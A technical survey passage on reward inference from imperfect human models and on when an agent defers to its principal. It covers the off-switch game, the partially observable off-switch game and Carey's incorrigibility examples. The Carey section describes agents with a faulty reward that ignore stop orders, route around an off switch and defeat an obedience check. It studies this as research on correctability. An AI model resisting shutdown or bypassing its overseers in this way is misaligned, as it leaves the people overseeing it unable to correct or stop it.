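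The most informative test used two arms with success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 rounds and a disaster probability of about 1 percent per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent kept an ordinary prior over the order of the arms, but guarded against the worse of the safe and risky worlds. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

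| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Disaster rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage from a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, caution led to high regret. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds, and the maximum in a safe world is 40.

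The Bayesian agent's prior had to be extremely wrong to cause the large loss. Once an agent knows which arm succeeds more often, choosing it gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent that maximises expected value avoids that arm whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that gave the risky world a prior of 10 percent, still far below the true 99 percent, would have avoided the arm as soon as it could tell the two apart.

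## Inferring a principal's goals from a wrong model of the principal

A model of a human principal is harder to test than a microphone, which an engineer can check by playing sounds from known positions. Nobody can observe the principal's goals directly, so the agent has to infer them from behaviour. If the model is wrong, the agent may infer the wrong goals and then pursue them efficiently.

### The assistance game

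*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the standard setting for this problem, also known as the *assistance game*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the assistance game, a principal and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter $\theta$, the principal's goal. The principal knows $\theta$, but the agent starts with only a prior over it. At each step, both see the physical state, act, and see each other's action.

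Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the principal acts as if alone, but in an assistance game the principal may do better by teaching the agent. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the principal and a staple $1-\theta$. The principal makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let $\theta$ be 0.52, and let the agent consider all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

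A principal acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The agent would then infer that $\theta$ exceeds 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.8. If the principal instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1, the agent infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. This choice loses 0.04 at the start but raises the total by 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a POMDP with a single decision-maker can represent this two-player game. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the agent and a rule that tells the principal what to do under each possible goal. The hidden state again combines the physical state and the goal, and the observation is the principal's action. For every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP has the same value. The agent therefore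 needs to remember only the physical state and its belief about $\theta$ to act optimally.

This POMDP takes a lot of computation to solve because there are so many possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two cooks who can each add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, when only one of them knows the recipe. With two possible recipes, the coordinator chooses among $4^2\times4=64$ combinations at each step. With ten recipes, there are about 4.2 million.

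Malik and colleagues avoid this growth. When a planner evaluates a plan for the agent, it already knows how the agent would respond to each of the principal's actions. It can therefore calculate the value $Q(s,a;\theta)$ of each of those actions under each goal, and use a human model to predict the principal's choice. The planner then has to compare only the agent's own four actions. The principal needn't be perfectly rational, as long as the choice depends on these values. A common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*,

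$$\Pr(a\mid s,\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}$$

under which better actions are more likely, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Malik and colleagues also adapted PBVI, the point-based planner, to use this calculation.

Planning guarantees for POMDPs therefore extend to assistance games, with the added condition that the principal behaves as the human model predicts.

### The peanuts out of sight

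The human model is part of the observation function, so an error in it has the same effect as an error about a sensor. Unlike with a sensor error, however, poor results won't necessarily lead the agent to correct the human model, because the agent never sees the true reward.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. Suppose an agent watching the shopper assumes they saw both. Its model of the shopper assigns a probability of 0.9 to buying the flashy pack if the shopper likes flashy packaging, and 0.1 if the shopper prefers the cheap pack. Each flashy purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the shopper likes flashy packaging by nine. If the odds start even, three purchases raise them to 729 to 1, which makes the agent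 99.9 percent sure.

The cheap pack is out of sight, so either kind of shopper would buy the flashy one every time. The purchases are therefore no evidence of the shopper's taste, and the correct belief is still 0.5. The agent has become confident in a hypothesis that its data don't support, which can happen whenever none of its hypotheses matches the environment.

If the agent takes over the shopping, it will buy the flashy pack every week. In the room with the echo, a record of rewards would reveal the error after a few dozen door openings, but here the agent has no such record if the shopper says nothing about the peanuts.

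Comparing the model's predictions with the purchases doesn't help much either. The agent gives a flashy purchase about a 90 percent chance each time, and the shopper always makes one. After 38 purchases, the data are more than 100 times as likely if the shopper always buys the flashy pack as they are under the agent's model. But a designer might respond by raising the model's 0.9 to 1, which would make it fit perfectly and leave the wrong conclusion in place. The human model's L1 error is 0.2 for a shopper who likes flashy packaging and 1.8 for one who doesn't, and someone who trusts the inferred goal will measure only the smaller error.

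The agent can do better if it treats visibility as part of the hidden state. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to the cheap pack always being out of sight. After three purchases, it gives an 80 percent probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging, instead of 99.9 percent. After twenty, the probability falls to 60 percent, because such an unbroken run is more likely if the shopper has no alternative. The agent could also move the cheap pack into plain view, which would make its original probabilities correct from then on.

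### Wrong assumptions about the available choices

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error *choice-set misspecification*, where the principal picks from one set of options but the agent interprets the choice as if it came from another. They simulated it on four 20-by-20 grids, where a principal demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava and the agent infers how bad lava and delay are. Each row of the table averages 24 random pairs of choice sets. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than an agent that knows the real set, so it is negative when the agent earns more.

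| Best option open to the principal? | Set the agent assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too narrow | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too wide | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too wide | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the agent's behaviour enough to matter. A few cases in the last row were disastrous, with a regret of up to 24.7 when reaching the goal was worth only 2. In these cases, the principal's best available route was the worst route in the set that the agent assumed, so the agent concluded that the principal wanted long routes through lava when the principal wanted the opposite.

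The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret when the principal would make the same choice from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret in such cases is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. But in the peanut example, the assumed set is too wide and the error is still severe. When the real set contains at least two options of different value, the principal's choice is always better than some other option in it, and any wider set also contains that option. The shopper, however, sees only one pack, which may be the worse of the two that the agent considers. A wide set also removes a way to detect a wrong human model. If the principal does something outside the assumed set, the agent knows that the model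 is wrong and can switch to a safe default.

Random choice sets may not resemble the ones people actually consider. In a separate test, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who takes the word "goal" literally and considers only routes that end there, although a route that avoided the lava would have been better. This plausible error caused a regret of 0.67.

### When small errors stay small

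No model of a human will be exact, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give one negative and one positive answer. They consider an agent that picks the reward parameters that make the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, and the error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

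The negative result applies to problems with continuous actions. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a possible principal whose behaviour diverges from the model by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof adds narrow spikes to the principal's action probabilities, exactly at the demonstrated actions. If a spike makes some actions a billion times as likely as the model predicts, but contains only a thousandth of the total probability, the divergence is only about 0.02. An agent that doesn't know about the spike can still draw a completely wrong conclusion from an action inside it.

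Each demonstrated action is this principal's most likely choice, but the spikes together contain very little probability, so the principal would rarely produce such demonstrations. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice.

The positive result requires two assumptions. The correct human model must identify a unique reward from the data, and both human models must be *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least some $c>0$. Then

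$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the principal's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the human model, and the average on the right is over the states that the principal visits. With unlimited data, the argument is short. At the true parameters, the human model's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the divergence, so no other parameters can improve on it by more than that. Because of the curvature, moving a distance $d$ away from the best-fitting parameters raises the loss by at least $cd^2/2$. The true parameters therefore can't be further away than the inequality allows.

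Suppose a shopper sees both packs of peanuts and values the flashy one $\theta$ more than the other. The agent assumes that the shopper buys the flashy one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, but its eye-catching design affects the shopper's choices as much as an extra 0.2 of value would. If $\theta$ is 1, the shopper buys the flashy pack 76.9 percent of the time instead of the predicted 73.1 percent, and the agent infers that $\theta$ is 1.2. The divergence is 0.0037. If the agent considers values of $\theta$ between −2 and 2, $c$ is 0.105, and the inequality limits the error to 0.26, compared with an actual error of 0.2.

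The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the guaranteed distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It requires roughly that once an action starts becoming less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

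Hong and colleagues tested whether the positive result holds in practice. On three small grids, simulated people had to reach a goal worth 3, but could stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The agent assumed that people had neither bias and inferred the goal's value from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. The squared error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

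Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then shifted the agent's model of the human step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. As they did so, the agent estimated the pad's location more accurately, and they saw no sign of a small error in the human model causing a large error in the inferred reward.

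This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, and the imitation program replaced the real players. The final human model was also identical to the policy that produced the data, so the estimate had to improve by the end, but the experiment does show that the improvement was gradual.

### When small errors reverse the goal

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward parameters can be a poor guide to behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters greatly but not the ranking of policies. Reversing the sign of every reward does reverse the ranking, even when the rewards are so small that the parameters barely change.

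Their alternative, the *STARC distance*, compares rankings. For two reward functions, the calculation has three steps:

1. Remove everything that has no effect on how policies compare, such as a constant added to every reward.
2. Scale what remains to length 1.
3. Take half the distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance also limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward function, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

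Skalse and Abate call a human model robust if every reward function that explains the principal's behaviour under that model lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The model must also be able to explain any behaviour the principal might show, and must itself identify rewards to within $\epsilon$ when it is correct. Their earlier work classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it couldn't separate small errors from large ones. With a distance, they give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a Boltzmann-rational model $f$. It is robust to a principal who behaves according to $g$ exactly when

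$$g(R)=f(t(R)), \qquad d(R,t(R))\le\epsilon \quad\text{for every reward function } R$$

In other words, the principal must always act as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different goal.

The shopper with the bias of 0.2 acts like someone whose value for the flashy pack, $\theta$, is 0.2 higher. That seems harmless if $\theta$ is 1, but if $\theta$ is −0.1, the agent infers 0.1 and buys the wrong pack. The parameter error is 0.2 in both cases, but in the second the STARC distance is 1, the maximum.

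The same problem affects any human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. Shoppers with $\theta=0.01$ and $\theta=-0.01$ buy the flashy pack 50.25 and 49.75 percent of the time, so a tiny error in observed behaviour can make the agent mistake one preference for its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't solve this. If a shopper values the packs at 10.01 and 10, the rewards are large but the preference is just as weak.

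Errors in the assumed discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose a person can either take 0.5 now, or invest 94 now and receive 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.94, the investment has a net value of 0, so the person tends to take the 0.5. An agent that assumes a factor of 0.95 and knows everything except the size of the later payment will infer that it is about 98.9, an error of only about 1 percent. But at a factor of 0.95, the true payment of 100 gives the investment a net value of 1, while the agent values it at 0 and ranks it below the 0.5.

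Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen no matter how close the two discount factors are, in any environment where actions make a difference. For the standard human models, no guarantee with $\epsilon$ below 0.5 is possible. They prove the same for any error in the human model's transition probabilities. For example, on a slippery floor, a step to the right might land right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each landing place, and another gives −1, 2 and 2 respectively. A person who believes the floor is slippery expects 1 from either, so they behave the same under both. On a dry floor, where every step lands as intended, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

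If the agent assumes the wrong $\beta$, it misjudges how strongly the principal feels but still ranks policies correctly, so the error is harmless by this measure. The same error is serious when measured by parameter distance. If the true $\beta$ is twice the assumed one, the agent will infer a $\theta$ of 2 instead of 1. That would matter if the agent had to weigh the preference against a known difference in price.

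### Where the two analyses disagree

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance between rankings of policies |
| Error in the human model | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Any difference in the general condition; distance between policies for small perturbations |
| Main assumptions | Unique reward, strong log-concavity, bounded rewards | Finite states and actions; every reward function possible in the results on discounting and transitions |
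| Slightly wrong discount factor | Limit on squared error is proportional to the mistake | No guarantee below 0.5 |

The theorems don't contradict each other. In the investment example, the parameter error is small but the ranking is reversed. Hong and colleagues' rewards also depend only on the current state and action, which rules out the pair of reward functions from the slippery-floor example.

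Skalse and Abate's linear upper bounds can also be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.94 and 0.95, the upper bound on the divergence is 13.3. To reduce it to 0.01, the designer would need to know the person's discount factor to within about 0.000006. They point out that published estimates of human discounting vary widely.

The disagreement is about which cases matter. Hong and colleagues expect human biases to be well behaved, so that better human models steadily produce better rewards. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward function the principal might have, and small errors in the human model rule that out. They accept that a designer could avoid some of their results by excluding the problematic reward functions. For example, if the agent knew that the shopper's preference was at least 0.5 in either direction, a bias of 0.2 could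 never make it infer the opposite preference. But the designer would have to be sure that the true reward function was still included.

For an agent in an assistance game, the loss in value matters more than either distance. The simulation lemma applies because the agent plans with its whole belief about the goal rather than a single inferred reward function. Suppose the principal's behaviour depends only on the physical state and the goal, the agent's prior is correct, and its model of the principal has an L1 error of at most 0.02 for every state and goal. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.95, a perfect planner then loses at most 6.4 out of a possible 20, as in the earlier limit. This limit doesn't require log-concavity or a unique reward.

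The limit is compatible with both negative results. Confusing two shoppers who barely care about packaging does little harm, and demonstrations that rarely occur add little to the average. In the investment example, the small error in the discount factor causes a sizeable error in behaviour. With $\beta=1$, the person invests 38 percent of the time, but the agent's model, given the true payment, predicts 62 percent, an L1 error of 0.49.

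But the limit applies to the average over the prior. A principal whose goal had a prior probability of 1 percent could lose everything with little effect on that average. The designer also has to know the human model's error under every goal, including goals the observed principal doesn't have, which is easy to miss, as the peanut example shows.

### Principals who teach

People who know that an agent is learning from them may change their behaviour to be more informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare *literal* principals, who simply pursue their goal, with *pedagogic* ones, who choose actions that teach the agent their goal. An agent is likewise literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of principal it assumes it has.

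In the paper's example, an agent watches its principal walk and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal principal uses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic one always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both use the pavement. If the agent starts with even odds and sees the principal on the pavement, it gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed if it assumes the principal is literal, and rules it out if it assumes the principal is pedagogic.

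The table gives each pair's average log loss on whether the grass is allowed.

| Agent | Principal | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | Infinite |

The last pair does worst because a literal principal sometimes uses the pavement when the grass is allowed, and the pedagogic agent assigns that case zero probability.

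Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, apart from possible ties, in every game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof compares each pair in the table with the next. With a pedagogic principal, a pedagogic agent does at least as well as a literal one because it is the best response to that principal. With a literal agent, a pedagogic principal does at least as well as a literal one because the theorem assumes that teaching a literal agent never lowers the payoff. With a literal principal, a literal agent does at least as well as a pedagogic one because it is the best response. If a designer doesn't know which kind of principal the agent will meet, wrongly assuming a literal one is therefore safer than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one.

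They tested this with existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the agent had to infer which of the eight combinations was true. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic agent did worse with literal participants than the literal agent did with participants who were teaching. Even when participants were trying to teach, the literal agent did slightly better than the pedagogic one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

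One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal agent's hardly changed. The pedagogic agent would still have been ahead, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

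Giving the pedagogic agent a more accurate human model didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example that has two goals and three actions. Given the true goals, one human model assigns nine recorded choices four times the probability that another does. But when an agent uses each model to infer the goals from those choices, the true goals get a joint probability of 0.125 under the first model and 0.148 under the second. (The second figure corrects an error in their printed formula.) The first model is better at predicting an action that only one goal produces, but that action identifies the goal under either model. The second is better at predicting the ambiguous action, where inference depends on the exact probabilities. Testing how well a human model predicts behaviour therefore doesn't show how well an agent can use it to infer goals.

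### Biases that carry information

People also depart from rationality without meaning to. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than keeping the prior. In the peanut example, if the two kinds of shopper are equally likely, an agent that keeps its prior has a log loss of 0.69, while one that updates on three purchases has an average log loss of 3.3. The second agent does worse because it is nearly certain and wrong half the time.

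They also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the agent has the right model of it. A perfectly rational shopper always buys the preferred pack, so the purchases never show how strong the preference is. A Boltzmann-rational shopper with $\beta=1$ buys it 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 more, so the agent can infer the strength of the preference from how often the shopper buys the wrong pack.

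Chan and colleagues tested several biases on 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias, at some strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality, except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism, in which a person overestimates the chance of good outcomes, helped the most.

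The comparison somewhat favoured the biases, because it used the most informative strength of each and the agent knew the exact bias. Chan and colleagues report that an agent that assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength can still do better than one that assumes noisy rationality.

A designer still has to find out which bias a person has, and observing their behaviour may not be enough. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an agent can't learn both the reward function and the human model from the same behaviour by looking only for the simplest joint explanation. A taste for flashy packaging would explain the shopper's purchases just as well as a failure to notice the cheap pack, so an agent needs other evidence to tell which is true, such as a purchase made with both packs in view.

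## Deciding when to defer to a principal

An agent that is unsure of its principal's goals can infer them from the principal's past behaviour, but it can also ask a question, propose an action and wait for approval, or let the principal switch it off. These options limit the harm from a wrong inference only if the agent uses them, and it makes that decision using the same model that produced the inference.

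### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this decision to a single round. An agent is considering an action worth $U$ to its principal. The principal knows $U$, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can

- act at once and bypass the off switch, for a value of $U$;
- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- wait, so that the principal either allows the action or switches the agent off.

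Let $q(U)$ be the probability that the principal allows an action worth $U$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[q(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Waiting and acting have different results only when the principal says no, so waiting is better if the principal's refusals prevent more harm than benefit on average. A principal who never makes a mistake blocks only harmful actions, so waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly the best option if the agent thinks $U$ could be positive or negative.

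The advantage of waiting depends on a link between the principal's decision and $U$. If the agent models the principal's use of the switch as a random event independent of $U$, then $q$ is a constant and waiting can't beat the better of the other two options. An agent that is certain of $U$ also gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the principal might make a mistake.

For a normal belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

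$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[q'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $q'(U)$ is how steeply approval rises with value, and $C$ is the event that the principal overrules the agent's best guess. Suppose the principal perceives $U$ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 5 and allows whatever looks positive. With a mean of 5, waiting beats acting by 1.6 if $\sigma$ is 10 but falls short by 0.7 if $\sigma$ is 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

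### A confident agent with a good planner

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the principal makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time in either case. If the chance of +10 is $p$, the expected value of acting is $20p-10$, and the expected value of deferring to the principal is $9p-(1-p)=10p-1$.

| Chance of +10 | Act | Wait | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
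| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Waiting is best when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the agent's best guess is more reliable than the principal's decision.

Suppose the true chance is 0.6, but the nominal model has it as 0.95. The agent values acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, so it acts. It earns 2 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 5. The loss of 3 decomposes into −4 for the optimal-value part, 0 for planning and 7 for the fixed-policy part.

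If the agent had waited, the three parts would have been −4, 0.5 and 3.5, which add up to zero. Waiting is the best choice in the true environment, but it has a planning error of 0.5 in the nominal model. A planner that must choose one option and guarantees an error below 0.5 is therefore certain to make the wrong choice, while a planner with a looser guarantee of 1 might have waited. A tighter guarantee can thus make the outcome worse, although the looser one would have helped only by luck, since nothing makes a planner's errors cancel the model's.

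Errors in the human model can have the same effect. If the agent correctly puts $p$ at 0.6 but thinks that the principal is wrong 45 percent of the time, it values waiting at only 1.5, so it acts. Trusting the principal too much can also lower the agent's payoff. If $p$ really is 0.95 and the principal is wrong 45 percent of the time, an agent that thinks the principal is never wrong will wait and earn 5 instead of 9.

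Learning can push an agent's belief past the threshold for asking. In the peanut example, the agent's wrong human model multiplies the odds that the shopper likes flashy packaging by nine after each purchase. Suppose the agent could ask before buying, with stakes and an error rate similar to those in the table. If it starts from even odds, its belief rises to exactly 0.9 after one purchase, and it stops asking after the second. The correct belief is still 0.5, where asking is worth 4 and buying without asking is worth 0 on average.

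### Obedience with an incomplete list of values

In the off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that learns its principal's goals from orders. In each round, the principal orders one of several actions, and the agent either obeys or chooses a different one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the time it takes and what it costs. The principal alone knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action.

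If its model is correct, an agent that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well as one that always obeys. The first agent always obeys only if the principal is perfectly rational. An agent can improve on the principal's own decisions only by sometimes disobeying, so one that always obeys gives up any such improvement. In the long run, it gives up more when the principal makes more mistakes.

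The result can reverse when the model leaves out something the principal cares about. Suppose a passenger orders one of three routes because it is scenic, but the agent's model includes only time and cost. If that route is exactly halfway between the other two in both time and cost, no set of weights makes it better than both alternatives. The agent will never take it, however often the passenger asks. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, agents with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than agents that always obeyed. Agents with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than agents that always obeyed.

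Milli and colleagues also tested what happens if the agent misjudges how often the principal makes mistakes. An agent that ignores its prior and uses the weights under which the orders are most likely takes the same actions as it would with the right error rate, because the wrong rate rescales all the weights without changing which action is best. The Bayesian agent would be optimal with a correct model, but a wrong error rate can change its actions.

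For example, suppose the agent's prior gives a 90 percent chance that option A is better than option B by 1, and otherwise B is better by 1. The principal orders B. If the agent assumes the principal chooses the better option 73 percent of the time, the odds that A is better fall from 9 to 3.3, and it disobeys. If it assumes the principal is right 98 percent of the time, the odds fall to 0.18, and it obeys. An agent that ignores its prior obeys in both cases.

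The cruder estimate also provides a check on the model. An agent that uses it will obey a principal's first order whenever some set of weights makes that order the best. Milli and colleagues therefore had the agent obey its first ten orders and calculate, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

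### Agents that resist correction

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the reward function itself is wrong. (CIRL is another name for the assistance game.) In his example, a hidden parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe path is worth 1, and a risky path is worth $2-52\theta$, which is either 2 or $-50$. With probability 0.1, a programming mistake reverses the sign of the $\theta$ term, so the agent believes the risky path is worth $2+52\theta$.

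The faulty agent is uncertain about $\theta$, as the off-switch argument requires, but it values the risky path at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Even with ideal play in all other cases, the expected total is −1.05.

Adding an off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction to stop. Carey tried four repairs:

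- **A hard-coded response to the switch.** The principal orders the safe path, then orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. The expected value rises to 0.9. But if another route avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty agent takes it.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent now stops when told to, but an agent with the correct reward function also heads for shutdown, so the principal gets nothing.
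- **Compensation equal to what the agent expects to lose by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the agent can use the switch's parts for something else, the agent avoids it.
- **Exact indifference between shutdown and the best alternative.** The agent's choice is then often undefined. If it lets the principal break every tie, it defers whenever shutdown is possible and has little autonomy left.

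The earlier theorems don't cover this agent because they assume that its beliefs about the principal's goals are correct. Carey also constructed a case that defeats Milli and colleagues' check. In it, an agent's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carries out the bad one. The agent predicts the principal's orders perfectly throughout the trial period because it can't tell the two actions apart. It then repeats the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

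These examples show only what can happen, because Carey chose the probabilities in them. A sign error that leaves the rest of the agent working perfectly may be rare. But he points out that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar trouble, and that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has already failed.

### A principal who sees less than the agent

Even with a correct model, an agent doesn't always defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the agent and the principal each see only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant has code that should delete some files. The principal knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the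 code.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the principal's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, the highest possible. Acting without asking can therefore be optimal even when the principal is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

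Always waiting is optimal if the principal knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the principal knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving the principal more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, an assistant whose principal sees only the first digit always waits, for an average payoff of 1. When the principal sees the full version number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, which gives an average payoff of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for always waiting.

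Bypassing the principal maximises the shared payoff in such cases, but Garber and colleagues defend their interest in them by noting that a payoff function may not capture everything the principal wants. They don't claim that their examples are typical. Their model also assumes a single round, a rational principal and free feedback. They report that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original off-switch results depend on free feedback. In the example with ±10, if asking reduced the payoff by more than 3, acting would be the better choice even for an agent that correctly puts the chance of success at 0.6.

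### Wider priors, worst cases and advice

A wider prior is an obvious remedy for overconfidence. If the agent that watches the shopper assigns a 20 percent prior probability to the cheap pack being out of sight, its belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging never rises above about 0.80. With the same stakes as before, it keeps asking no matter how many purchases it sees. Milli and colleagues' result on extra features also supports using a richer model.

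However, the prior has to include the error that actually occurs. Carey argues that designers can't make an agent uncertain about everything that might matter, because exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and the approximations they use instead can contain mistakes. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty also lowered the value an agent produced, though it strengthened the agent's incentive to wait. The agent received a noisy signal of the principal's preference and produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

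Worst-case planning doesn't need a prior over $p$, but its result depends heavily on the criterion. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for both acting and waiting is $p = 0$, and a planner that maximises the worst-case value switches the agent off, while one that minimises the largest regret waits. With a principal who is wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting earns at most 1 less than the best option, whatever $p$ is. Acting or switching off can each fall short by 10. The limit of 1 depends on the human model but not on the agent's reward model. If the principal is wrong 45 percent of the time, it rises to 4.5.

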